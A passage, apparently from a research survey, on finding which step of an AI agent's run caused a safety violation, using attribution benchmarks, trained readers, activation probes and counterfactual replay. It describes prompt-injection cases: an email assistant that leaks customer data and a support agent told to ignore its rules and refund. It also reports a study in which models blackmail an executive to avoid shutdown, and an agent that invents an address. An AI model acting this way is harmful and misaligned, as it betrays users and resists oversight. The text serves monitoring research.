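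Somewhat better evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who found that most recorded steps require no intervention. They gave safe steps and intervention steps equal total weight in training so that routine steps would not dominate. They also allow more than one intervention step per run, counting intervention as correct anywhere from the first visible sign of risk to the last preventable step. But they also used existing safety datasets and examples generated to fill gaps, neither of which is a sample of ordinary agent use.

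A direct test of whether only a few steps decide safety in long runs would require estimating the probability of a violation at every step of unedited, unselected runs. Until someone does this on a large scale, this sparsity is a reasonable working assumption with little independent evidence.

### Harm that builds up

*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, goes against this assumption. Its premise is that the main danger is often a sequence of actions that are individually acceptable but harmful together. Each test case has a harmful objective and a series of steps towards it that each look legitimate.

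Suppose a company allows an agent to send a contractor up to 100 customer records a day, and the agent sends them ten at a time. The eleventh message in a day breaks the rule. It is the boundary step and probably also the safety-critical one, since the agent could have waited until the next day. But it looks just like the first ten. A monitor that examined each message without keeping a count would miss the violation, and so would a person who read only that part of the trajectory.

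The violation probability doesn't have to rise at the eleventh message either. If the user asked for 200 records and the agent never keeps count, a violation was almost certain from the start. Giving the agent a running total, or having it regularly check the total, would fix this, and the change would apply to every message.

Some harms have no threshold. For example, each additional detail about a customer may make the person slightly easier to identify, without any one detail being decisive. A rule can still set a limit, and a program can report the step that crosses it. Identifying that step is useful for enforcement but explains little about the harm, because most of the harm was already present one step earlier.

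*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on predicting harm from partial runs, uses a label between safe and unsafe. GPT-5.5 labelled 75,180 partial runs, each cut off at a chosen decision point. It labelled 25% unsafe, meaning that there was enough evidence that harm would follow. Another 30% got the middle label, for runs with a non-trivial risk but no explicit harmful intent. The runs were simulated and the decision points selected, so these percentages don't show how often each label would occur in real runs. But they are consistent with the idea that risk can stay at an intermediate level for a while before anything determines the outcome.

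### Steps that are harmful only together

Xiong and colleagues describe two ordinary steps that would together cause damage. An agent sets up a graphics workflow that depends on an older graphics driver. Later, for a separate model-training task, it plans to install a newer driver, which would break the graphics workflow. The original setup was fine, and so would be installing the newer driver on another machine.

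Skipping either step would prevent the damage, but the driver update is the better place to intervene. During the setup, the agent has no reason to expect a conflict. By the update, its history contains the information it needs, and it may be able to train the model on the old driver or ask the user first. More generally, when two steps cause harm together, the later one is more likely to be safety-critical in Lee and colleagues' sense. But the evidence is in the earlier step, so a monitor that reads only recent steps would see a routine update.

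Li and colleagues include runs of a similar kind in *ATBench*, where a risk enters early and takes effect several turns later.

In other cases the agent takes only one harmful action, but it must combine several observations to see why the action is harmful. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on everyday hazards that become visible only when two harmless facts are combined. One screen might show that a guest has a nut allergy, and another might list the ingredients of a dish. Ordering the dish is the single decisive step, but neither screen alone shows that it is dangerous. According to *SEAM*, earlier benchmarks contain the harm in one recognisable element, even when the agent's instructions are harmless. If so, scores on those benchmarks may overstate how easily a monitor can find the critical step in cases like this one.

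### Several sufficient causes

A run may also contain several steps that would each make it unsafe on their own. In the fan-cleaning run, the agent tried to wipe a running fan with a wet towel and later tried to finish with the tap on. Correcting only one of these choices leaves the run unsafe because of the other. Lee and colleagues handle this by repairing one hazard, letting the run continue, and going back again when the next one appears. Such runs are probably common in *IS-Bench*, which has nearly three conditions per risky task.

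This creates a problem for the obvious test of responsibility, which is to change one step and see whether the harm disappears. In the fan run, the harm remains when either step is changed alone, so neither counts as responsible. In the driver example, changing either step prevents the harm, so both count as fully responsible. Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of changes, can divide responsibility between the steps in both cases.

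The violation probability gives a different result, which depends on the order of events. If the agent had been allowed to wipe the running fan, the probability would have risen to 1 at that moment, and leaving the tap on could not have raised it further. This correctly identifies when the run became unsafe, but it is misleading for retraining, because an agent that learned only to switch off the fan would still leave the tap running.

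### Harm spread over several agents

When several agents share a task, each agent's record may show only part of what happened. Suppose one agent exports customer records for a backup, a second merges them with sales figures, and a third publishes the result on a page it mistakes for an internal one. Each agent has a plausible reason for its action. Gu and colleagues found few multi-agent workflows in existing safety datasets, and generated new ones in which the pressure to act unsafely comes from another agent or builds up as agents delegate work.

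In this setting, one agent's choice can also be part of another's environment. The merging agent chose to merge the file, but for the publishing agent, the merged file came from the environment. If $p$ is the chance that the group as a whole causes a violation, the bound on large changes still holds and does not grow with the number of agents. But a hundred agents can each make a small contribution, and retraining one may achieve little if another would do the same work in its place. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their categories, designed for single agents, do not fully capture how responsibility divides in such a group.

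### The objection to root causes

Accident researchers have long objected to the search for a single root cause. An accident in a complex system usually needs several conditions at once, and the one called the "root cause" may be where the investigation stopped or what was easiest to fix. The email leak depended on the altered page and the assistant's plan, but also on the assistant having access to customer data when its task called only for a sales report, and on the company letting attachments go out unchecked. Changing any of these would have prevented the leak or made it much less likely.

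Datasets can build in the same simplification. *ATBench* gives each unsafe run one risk source, one type of failure and one type of harm. If several labels fit, the annotators choose the one most central to the main chain of causes. Li and colleagues do this to keep the scoring stable, and it probably does, but the data then leave out the other causes.

Even with this simplification, causes seem harder to label than outcomes. Human reviewers audited all 1,000 runs and corrected five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts (0.5%) and 165 of the finer labels (about 11%). The comparison is only suggestive, because some of those corrections may reflect mistakes by the program that generated the runs, and the finer labels have more categories to choose from.

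The usual reply is that developers have to make a repair at some step. They cannot train an agent on "a combination of circumstances". They need a particular context and a better action to take in it, and a monitor needs a particular action to block. Locating a step then means choosing where to intervene, and several steps may qualify. This reply seems right, and it answers the objection for retraining and blocking.

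An analysis of the steps is not enough for an incident report. Before step 1, the assistant already had access to the customer file, and there was no check on attachments. The effect of both is already part of the starting probability $q(h_1)$, which the analysis does not explain. The analysis could locate the assistant's plan perfectly and still give the company no reason to restrict access to the file.

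## Finding the responsible step by reading the record

The easiest way to look for a responsible step is to give a language model the record of a finished run and ask which step was responsible. The model receives the task, the numbered messages and tool calls, and sometimes the correct answer. It returns a step number, usually with an explanation. This doesn't require restoring the environment or running the agent again, so it works for any run that left a log. Most of the research is about failed tasks, and the usual measure is *step accuracy*, the share of runs in which the model names the exact step that the dataset marks as the decisive error.

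### Three ways to read a log

For their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 logs of failed runs, in which teams of language-model agents tried to answer questions about the real world. In most of them, an algorithm had assembled the team for the question, and these logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps. Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures, mainly with GPT-4o:

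- *All at once*: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- *Step by step*: the model sees the log one step at a time and says whether the latest step contains a mistake. The search stops at the first yes.
- *Binary search*: the model reads the whole log and says which half contains the mistake. It then gets only that half, and this repeats until one step is left.

Each procedure has a weakness. When the model reads the whole log at once, it has to find one step in a long text. When it goes step by step, it has to judge each action before seeing its consequences, and one false alarm ends the search. Binary search cannot recover from a wrong choice, and a log of 100 steps takes up to seven choices. A model that gets each one right 80% of the time gets all seven right only 21% of the time.

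Going step by step gave the best step accuracy, averaging 14.2% across both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer. Random guessing averages 11.6% in the same four settings. On the short logs, reading everything at once scored 12.5% with the correct answer and 13.5% without it, both below the 19.1% for random guessing. Reading everything at once was much better at naming the responsible agent, averaging 53.5%.

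Most of the individual verdicts were wrong, but the mistakes partly cancelled out over many logs. All three procedures identified the Magentic-One agent that made the largest number of decisive errors, so a developer could have used any of them to learn which agent to work on first.

### Chance, near misses and uncertain labels

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but newer scores are just as easy to misread. A random guess is right with probability $1/n$ in a run of $n$ steps, which is 11% for 9 steps, 3.4% for 29 and 1% for 100. In Who&When, logs average roughly 9 steps for the algorithm-assembled teams and 29 for Magentic-One, but short logs pull the average chance level up to 19.1% and 4.2% respectively. A score of 20% is therefore close to chance for the algorithm-assembled teams and almost five times chance for Magentic-One.

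Some studies also count near misses. On the Magentic-One logs, reading everything at once found the exact step about 4% of the time, but came within three steps 30% of the time and within five steps 43% of the time. Much of this increase would occur even with random guesses, because a margin of five steps on either side covers up to 11 steps, or 38% of a 29-step log. Going step by step scores highest on exact matches and with a margin of one step, but reading everything at once scores highest with a margin of two or more.

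Finding a step close to the responsible one is enough for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but may not be for retraining. In the email run, training the assistant only on the attachment at step 4 would leave the bad plan at step 3 uncorrected.

The labels are uncertain too. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 logs, or 27 minutes per log. Each annotated a third of them and flagged 15–30% of their own labels as uncertain. They discussed the flagged logs until everyone agreed, then checked each other's work. A log can still be ambiguous after the experts agree on a label. If a fifth of the logs had two equally good answers, even an ideal reader would match the agreed labels only about 90% of the time.

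### Training a model on labelled failures

Labeling a log by hand takes 27 minutes, which is too slow for training a model on thousands of runs. Some methods learn from the outcomes of whole runs instead of step labels. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated step labels automatically, using runs from six multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

For a failed run, they gave a language model, DeepSeek-R1, the log, any error messages and the correct solution. Going through the steps in order, the model proposed a small correction that was not supposed to reveal the full solution, and the system continued from the corrected step. They labelled the first step at which a correction led to success as the responsible one. For a successful run, they corrupted the action at a random step and let the system continue. If the run then failed, they labelled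 the corrupted step as responsible. The two methods produced over 2,000 labelled runs.

They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these runs with GRPO. The model reads a log and outputs an agent and a step. Half of its reward depends on naming the right agent. The other half depends on how far the predicted step $\hat{t}$ is from the labelled step $t^*$:

$$r_{\text{step}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{t}-t^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

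With $\sigma = 1$, as in the paper, an exact match scores 1, a miss by one step scores 0.61, and a miss by three steps scores 0.01. An output in the wrong format scores 0.

When the model had no access to the correct answers, training raised its step accuracy on Who&When from 5.6% to 37.3% on the short logs and from 3.5% to 20.7% on the Magentic-One logs. This is a large improvement for a small model. The claim that it beats much larger models has weaker support. Under the same conditions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher on the short logs (38.8%) and lower on the Magentic-One logs (19.0%), where the difference was one log out of 58.

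The automatic labels also have problems. DeepSeek-R1 knew the solution, so its corrections could give the agents information they couldn't have had at that point. A single re-run can also succeed by luck. Suppose the system solves the task in 30% of attempts whatever happens at the first three steps. The procedure would then identify one of those steps as the mistake 66% of the time, even if the real mistake came much later. Corrupting a successful run avoids the search for a mistake, but an artificial mistake may be easier to spot than a natural one.

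### Following an error through the log

The first visible symptom of a mistake can appear long after the mistake itself. In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a team of agents had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales and named the wrong one. Untrained Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. The actual mistake was at step 2, when an agent downloaded a file with the wrong date, but the evidence for this appeared only at step 11.

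Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, deal with this by having a language model map how the steps depend on each other before it assigns blame. The input is the task and the log of a failed run. The method has four stages:

1. Link each step to the later steps that use it. Some links follow from the format of the log, such as a tool call and its result. For others, the model has to notice that a later step relies on something an earlier one said.
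2. List the steps that may have violated the requirements of the task.
3. Trace where each suspected error came from and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected it. This produces a second graph, which shows how errors spread.
4. Choose the decisive error. The model considers whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point, and whether doing so would have rescued the task.

Long logs are split into segments, and the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

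In one Who&When log, the agents have to count the films that appear in both of two top-ten rankings. At step 12, an agent retrieves a table with the needed information. At step 16, another agent compares the rankings but leaves out *Demon Slayer*, which is tenth in one of them, and includes the film just below it. Step 19 gives the answer as five films instead of six. The graph links step 12 to step 16 and step 16 to step 19. The method attributes the error to step 16, as the annotators did, because step 12 supplied correct data and step 19 only passed on the wrong count.

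DeFA reached a step accuracy of 52.7% on all 184 logs with the model GLM-5.2. The best of the three original procedures, binary search, reached 31.5% with the same model, and the strongest of the newer competitors reached 43.5%. The error-spreading links in DeFA's last stage seem to matter, because accuracy dropped to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues removed them but kept the same candidate steps.

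DeFA's advantage is mostly in exact matches. When answers within three steps counted as correct, DeFA scored 71.7% and reading everything at once scored 68.5%. With a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading everything at once scored higher, at 72.8% to DeFA's 69.0%. DeFA also still performs poorly on long logs, with an exact accuracy of only 17.2% on those of 33 to 130 steps.

### Using activations instead of answers

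A language model computes a vector of numbers, called a *hidden state* or activation, for each token at each layer. Two 2026 papers use these vectors to find the responsible step instead of asking the model to identify it.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, run the log through Qwen3.5-27B without changing that model. They average the hidden states over the tokens of each action, keep a few layers that best separate responsible steps from the rest, and compress the result. Part of this compressed description measures how far the step is from the average step of a successful run. A small trained network then reads the descriptions of all the steps and gives each step $t$ a score $\alpha_t$. Its main training loss is

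$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\alpha_{t^*})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\exp(\alpha_t)}$$

which falls as the score of the labelled step $t^*$ rises relative to the others. Two further terms train the network to give responsible steps different internal representations from other steps. The output is a ranking of steps, with no explanation.

After training on a separate dataset, ReCast ranked the labelled step first in 45.4% of the short Who&When logs and 33.3% of the Magentic-One logs. It seems to gain little from information about later steps. When Jin and colleagues replaced the network with one that scores each step separately, accuracy on all logs fell only from 41.6% to 40.5%, which is within the variation between training runs. The hidden states at a step reflect everything before it but nothing after it. ReCast's scores may therefore depend mostly on how a mistaken step looks in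 context, and much less on its consequences.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail at this task because they lack the information or because they don't use it when they answer. They trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that scores each step by a weighted sum of the values in the model's hidden state at the end of that step, and chose the highest-scoring step. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of three prompting methods found the right step in 14.3% of the short test logs, while the probe found it in 47.6%. On the Magentic-One logs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%.

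They call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", but the comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on Who&When logs with marked errors and the prompted model was not. The probe might have learned patterns in the dataset, such as which kinds of step the annotators tend to blame.

In their second, more informative experiment, they looked for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that focus on the responsible step just before the model answers. They then fed the step these heads focused on into other heads that help determine the answer. This *grafting* raised the same model's accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2% on the short logs. On the Magentic-One logs, accuracy rose from 7.1% to 10.7%, which is one extra log out of 28. The model therefore seems to have at least some usable information that it doesn't use, although the researchers needed labelled logs to choose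 the heads.

The models in these experiments have at most 7 billion parameters. The gap may be smaller in frontier models, because their ordinary answers already do about as well as the small models' probes. On the same short logs, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 5 scored 50.8%. On the Magentic-One logs, both scored 35.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.3%. With only 28 logs, that last figure is compatible with a true accuracy of about 24% to 58%, so these scores are weak evidence of which model is better.

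### How far reading has improved

The studies use different models and different selections of logs, so the safest comparison is between a method and ordinary prompting within the same study.

| Method | Who&When logs | Best ordinary prompting in the same study | Method's step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | Short | 38.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 37.3% |
| AgenTracer | Magentic-One | 19.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 20.7% |
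| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 31.5% (same model) | 52.7% |
| ReCast | Short, 124 logs | 32.3% (Qwen3.5-27B) | 45.4% |
| ReCast | Magentic-One, 58 logs | 21.3% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 33.3% |
| Linear probe, Qwen 2.5 7B | Short, 63 logs | 14.3% (same model) | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, Qwen 2.5 7B | Magentic-One, 28 logs | 7.1% (same model) | 28.6% |

Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when they share a benchmark name. On Who&When Pro, a newer dataset in which researchers deliberately inserted the errors, reading the whole record at once found the right step 68–72% of the time in tests by Deng and colleagues, but 21–33% of the time in tests by Jin and colleagues. The two groups used different models and different parts of the dataset, and may have applied different scoring rules. Comparing the baseline from one paper with the new method from the other could therefore make the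 method look much better or worse than it is.

The inserted errors also seem easier to find than natural ones. With GLM-5.2 and the same procedure, accuracy was 69.7% on Who&When Pro and 17.9% on the original logs. Part of this difference may be due to the length of the runs, or to Pro accepting more than one answer for some of them. ReCast reached 91.4% on Pro after training on other runs from the same dataset. A developer with natural failures in long logs should expect accuracy much closer to DeFA's 17.2%.

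The best systems now find the exact step in about half of the Who&When logs, compared with about one in seven in 2025. Some of the improvement may come from newer models having been trained on the dataset, which has been public since 2025.

### When the task may have succeeded

The methods above start from a known failure, and a wrong answer can usually be traced to an earlier step. In the film example, the wrong count at step 19 leads back to the comparison at step 16. But a safety violation may not affect the answer. When the agent serves the noodles and leaves the burner on, no later step uses the burner, so there is no wrong result to trace. The reader has to know the safety condition and notice that an action is missing. The email leak would suit DeFA better, because its graph could show the path of the customer data from the planted instruction to the attachment.

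Other parts of these methods would need changes too. ReCast compares each step with successful runs, but a successful run can be unsafe, so the comparison would have to use runs that were both successful and safe. AgenTracer's search would have to check that a correction kept the run safe and still completed the task, because checking only for safety would accept corrections that make the agent do nothing.

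In *HINTBench*, the clearest test on safety, Wang and colleagues gave models finished runs and asked whether each run was unsafe, which steps were risky and what kind of fault each risky step contained. Unlike Who&When, the test includes safe runs, so a model that always blames some step loses points. The faults fall into five categories: exceeding what the user authorised, misusing tools, stating facts without evidence, skipping required checks, and losing track of what has already happened. In one run, a hotel address lookup times out and the agent gives the user an invented address, which counts as stating facts without evidence.

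The main score is F1, which combines the share of reported steps that are correct with the share of marked steps that the model finds. A reported step counts as correct if it is within three steps of a marked one.

| | Finding the step | Also naming the category (5) | Also naming the exact type (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained human evaluators | 89.6 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4 | 45.9 | 36.1 |
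| GPT-5.5 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 33.6 |

The first two columns come from the test with five categories and the last from a separate test with twelve types. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 on deciding whether a run was unsafe, so it could often detect problems without locating them. More reasoning time made little difference to how well it located them.

The margin of three steps inflates the results in the first column, because a random guess would often count as correct. Each marked step has a window of up to seven steps around it, and risky runs have 2.3 marked steps on average. In a run of 24 steps, these windows would cover about two thirds of the run if they didn't overlap.

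A stricter score in the same paper has a different flaw. It counts a run as correct only if the model reports exactly the right steps and fault categories, or no steps when the run is safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 13.4% of the 536 runs right, but a program that always answers "safe" would get 25.4%, because 136 of the runs are safe.

Skipped checks were among the hardest faults to find. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed more than 48% of them and a similar share of the factual faults. This fits the general pattern that omissions are hard to find, since the log contains no entry for the check the agent should have made.

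Wang and colleagues also cut off the unsafe runs just after the first risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 87.5% of the complete unsafe runs but only 40.3% of the shortened ones. The later steps evidently helped, either because they showed the consequences or because many of the runs contained further faults.

Human agreement is harder to judge than it looks from the table. The human evaluators trained with the annotation team, so their scores show how well people can apply a shared set of rules. The annotators accepted or rejected complete generated runs, in which the intended faults already had positions, rather than choosing the risky steps independently. Pairs of annotators agreed on 80.8% of these decisions (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the dataset keeps only runs that all three accepted. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the disputed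 cases that an investigator would find hardest. The labels in *StepSafe* also depend on reading the record, since a language model assigned its landmarks.

### Why a plausible account does not establish the cause

A claim that a step caused a violation is a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at that step. The log records only what happened, so a model's explanation that the run would have been safe without step 3 is a prediction about a run that nobody has carried out.

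Sometimes this prediction is easy. If the agent had read the film table correctly at step 16, it would have had little left to do but count, and its answer would almost certainly have been six. But replacing the email assistant's plan at step 3 would not prevent the leak, because the assistant obeys every instruction it finds on a web page, yet blaming that plan would sound just as convincing as blaming the misread table.

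The tap example shows that more careful reading can't always solve this. The two agents differed in how likely they were to remember the tap later, so a different missed chance mattered most for each. Yet both could leave the same log. A model that reads only that log has to give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. To tell the agents apart, the model would need other runs of the same agent.

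High step accuracy does not remove the problem either, because the labels in Who&When are also judgments people made by reading the record. A perfect score would mean only that the model agrees with the annotators. Re-runs by Shen and colleagues show that a step marked as a mistake often does not measurably lower the chance of success.

Reading the record still takes little effort and can help decide which steps to test. DeFA's candidates for the final choice included the annotated step in 83.2% of the logs, though its final choice was right in only 52.7%. Testing a step requires running the agent again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for this requirement, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) implements such a test by resampling the agent's choice at a step and measuring how the outcomes change.

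## Testing a step by re-running the trajectory

Counterfactual replay tests a step by returning the agent to it and letting the run continue differently. The procedure is:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's context to just before step $k$. All earlier steps keep their recorded actions.
2. Redraw the action at step $k$ from the agent's policy, or replace it with a chosen alternative.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat from the same point until there are $K$ new runs.
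4. Check each new run for a safety violation and calculate the share that contain one.
5. Compare this share with the share when the agent keeps its original action, or with the outcome of the recorded run.

These shares estimate the violation probabilities assumed in the email example. The share estimates $q(h_k)$ when the action is redrawn, $q(h_k, y_k)$ when the original action is kept, and $q(h_k, y')$ when an alternative $y'$ is forced.

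A single re-run is weak evidence, because the agent's choices vary between attempts. In *BLINDSPOT*, GPT-5.6 Sol violated the policy in 3% of test configurations when it had one attempt at each, and at least once in 11% when it had ten. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 23% and 51%. Some of this variation comes from the simulated user, who reacts to what the agent says. A rate estimated from 20 runs has a standard error of up to 0.11, and one from 100 runs up to 0.05.

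### Five ways to change a run

*Causal Agent Replay* is a software tool for this kind of test. Its main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The tool can change such a run in five ways:

- *Redraw the action.* The agent chooses again in exactly the same context.
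- *Force an action.* The agent has to refuse the refund, for example, and then continues on its own.
- *Replace an observation.* The order lookup returns something else, such as a note that the order is not eligible.
- *Edit the context.* The planted instruction disappears from the customer's message.
- *Swap the policy.* A different model takes over from this step.

The tool uses redrawing to attribute responsibility, because a redrawn action is always one the agent might have taken. But redrawing can miss a habitual mistake, because the agent will probably repeat it. Forcing an action avoids this problem, but somebody has to supply the safe alternative. AgenTracer, for example, got its replacement actions from a model that had seen the correct solution.

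Editing the context is useful when no single choice by the agent matters, as when it obeys every instruction it reads. Deleting an instruction would show whether the problem came from it.

### Redrawing one step also redraws the later ones

Suppose a run has three steps and only step 2 affects safety. The agent made the bad choice there, and would make it again in 30% of redraws. Since the agent continues on its own after a redrawn step, redrawing step 1 gives it a new chance at step 2 as well:

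| Step where the replay starts | Steps the agent chooses again | Violation rate | Reduction from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0 |

Step 1 is irrelevant but appears to matter as much as step 2, so we can't identify the responsible step by looking for the largest effect.

*Causal Agent Replay* deals with this by choosing the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. The paper calls this step the "point of commitment", because letting the agent choose again at a later step no longer rescues the run. In the table, the rule correctly selects step 2.

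The rule has a problem when a later step has a small effect, because whether the interval excludes zero depends on the number of rollouts. Suppose choosing again at a late step rescues the run 5% of the time. The following figures are illustrative, not results from the paper, and assume a 95% bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly drawing $K$ outcomes, with replacement, from the $K$ observed ones.

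With $K = 20$, we expect one rescued run. The interval is then 0 to 0.15, so the step doesn't count. It would count only if at least four of the 20 runs were rescued, which happens less than 2% of the time. With $K = 2{,}000$, about 100 runs are rescued and the interval is roughly 0.04 to 0.06, so the step almost always counts. Responsibility therefore falls on a later step in the larger experiment, even though the agent and the recorded run are the same.

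In the email run, the step that the rule selects depends on the number of rollouts. With 20 rollouts per step, it would most often select the plan at step 3. With 2,000, it would select the sending of the email at step 5, where choosing again rescues 10% of runs. The second answer isn't wrong, because step 5 is the last point where the assistant might choose differently. But it is less useful to a developer deciding what to retrain, even though it takes a hundred times as many rollouts.

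One remedy is to set a minimum effect in advance, such as 0.2, and choose the latest step that exceeds it. Another is to look at how much the effect drops from one step to the next. In a run that ended in a violation, the effect of redrawing step $k$ is $1 - q(h_k)$. The drop between neighbouring steps is therefore

$$\big[1 - q(h_k)\big] - \big[1 - q(h_{k+1})\big] = q(h_{k+1}) - q(h_k),$$

which is the change in the violation probability over step $k$. In the three-step example, the drop is zero over step 1 and 0.70 over step 2. More rollouts make these differences more precise without systematically moving the answer to a later step. They still miss habitual mistakes, which need a forced action.

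Errors in the safety check can also cause the latest-step rule to select the wrong step. Suppose a language model judges the outcomes and passes 5% of the runs that contain a violation. Every step after the violation, including a harmless closing message, would then seem to have an effect of 0.05. With 2,000 rollouts, the rule would select the last step of the run. Judging the unchanged run many times would reveal the error rate. *Causal Agent Replay* recommends rule-based checks for any result that people need to rely on.

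### Harm that needs two bad choices

Redrawing one step at a time also gives misleading results when two choices cause harm only together. Suppose a violation occurs only if the agent chooses badly at both step 1 and step 2. It did so in the recorded run, and would choose badly in 30% of redraws at either step, independently of the other. The violation rate then depends on which of the recorded choices the replay keeps:

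| Recorded choices kept | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Step 1 only | 0.30 |
| Step 2 only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Redrawing both choices lowers the violation rate by 0.91. Redrawing either one while keeping the other lowers it by 0.70, so the two separate effects add up to 1.40, more than the 0.91 from redrawing both. If the agent almost never repeated a bad choice, each effect would be close to 1, and adding them would count the harm twice.

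Ordinary replay from step 1 redraws both choices and has an effect of 0.91, while replay from step 2 has an effect of 0.70. The latest-step rule would select only step 2, although a good choice at step 1 would have prevented the harm just as reliably.

Shapley values divide the total between the steps. The method starts with neither recorded choice in place, adds them one at a time, and records how much each addition raises the violation rate. It then averages over all possible orders. If step 1's choice goes in first, the rate rises from 0.09 to 0.30. If it goes in after step 2's, the rate rises from 0.30 to 1. Its share is therefore

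$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1.00 - 0.30)\big] = 0.455.$$

Step 2 gets the same share by symmetry, and the two add up to 0.91. On a synthetic model whose exact total is also 0.91, *Causal Agent Replay* estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and about zero for a third, which had no influence.

The changes in violation probability also add up to 0.91, but they depend on the order of the steps, with 0.21 at step 1 and 0.70 at step 2. They show how the danger grew during the run. The equal shares are a better guide to retraining, because an agent that always chose well at either step would never cause the harm.

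A run of $n$ steps has $2^n$ combinations of kept and redrawn choices, so the tool samples random orders of the steps instead of trying every combination. It pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise. When a combination comes up again, the tool reruns the agent, because reusing the earlier estimate would make the result look more certain than it is.

Calculating the shares is also difficult for real agents because it requires keeping a later action while redrawing an earlier one, and the two may no longer fit together. If the support agent looks up a different order on the second attempt, the recorded refund applies to an order it has not examined. The agent might never issue that refund after looking up the other order, in which case the result depends partly on a situation that wouldn't arise.

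The paper validates both methods only on small synthetic models with planted causes. In one, the middle of three steps determines the outcome, and the latest-step rule finds it. The other is the two-choice case above. These tests show that the calculations recover the right answer when the assumptions hold, but they don't measure how often the tool would find the responsible step in a long run by a real agent, where nobody knows the true violation probabilities and small late effects are likely to be common.

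### Replaying the reasoning within a step

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and replay can start from any sentence of it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) applied this to a blackmail scenario. The model works as a company's email assistant and learns from the inbox that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down at 5 pm. The researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail from each of four open models. At every sentence, they cut off the trace and regenerated the rest 100 times, and a language model classified each outcome.

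One study measured a sentence's importance by how far the distribution of outcomes shifted when a sentence with a different meaning replaced it. At first, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important, partly because models often return to an idea after it is removed. For example, if a replay removes a plan to threaten an executive, the model may form the same plan three sentences later, so the removal seems to have little effect.

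Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again from the point where a similar sentence reappeared, and counted how many rounds it took until the idea stopped recurring. They then recalculated importance using only the continuations in which the idea never recurred.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them barely changed the outcomes, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical) of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. The decision seems to have depended more on noticing the affair and planning how to use it than on the stated wish to survive, though someone reading the trace might well blame that wish.

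This result doesn't rule out a self-preservation motive. Removing the sentence leaves the emails about the shutdown in the context, so a model could still respond to the threat without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and note that a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes. Testing the motive would require changing the emails, which is closer to editing the context than to redrawing a sentence.

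The same team also tested whether adding a sentence of doubt, ethical concern or second thoughts to a trace could prevent blackmail. Sentences written by people or taken from another trace changed the blackmail rate very little. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled several continuations from the model at that point and picked one with the intended meaning, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely. The models continued as if the added sentence were not there after 11% of the sampled sentences, compared with 25–28% of the others.

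If a replay forces an action the agent would never have taken in that context, the agent may go straight back to its original course, and the step will look less important than it is. Sampling many actions from the agent and keeping a safe one should give a fairer test, but this is impractical when the agent rarely chooses a safe action.

In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues found an influence that did not come from any single sentence. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They picked 40 on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they took one trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of the trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers, lengthening the copied part one sentence at a time.

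The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the copied part grew. The hint had slightly biased many sentences, and the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% less common in hinted reasoning. If a planted instruction can influence an agent in the same way, replay would show the probability of a violation rising over many sentences or steps, with no clear point to repair. But the hint experiment used exam questions rather than agent runs, and in the blackmail experiment, some kinds of sentence mattered much more than others.

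### Branches that nobody has run

A counterfactual branch in a dataset may not come from a replay. *BLINDSPOT* can start a branch from a stored snapshot of the environment and replace the recorded action with one of nine interventions. These include allowing the action, adding a warning, narrowing the action's scope, requesting approval, blocking the action, and referring it to a person. The aim is to find the least restrictive intervention that prevents the harm.

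The benchmark distinguishes three kinds of branch:

- *Executed* branches run again in the environment from the snapshot.
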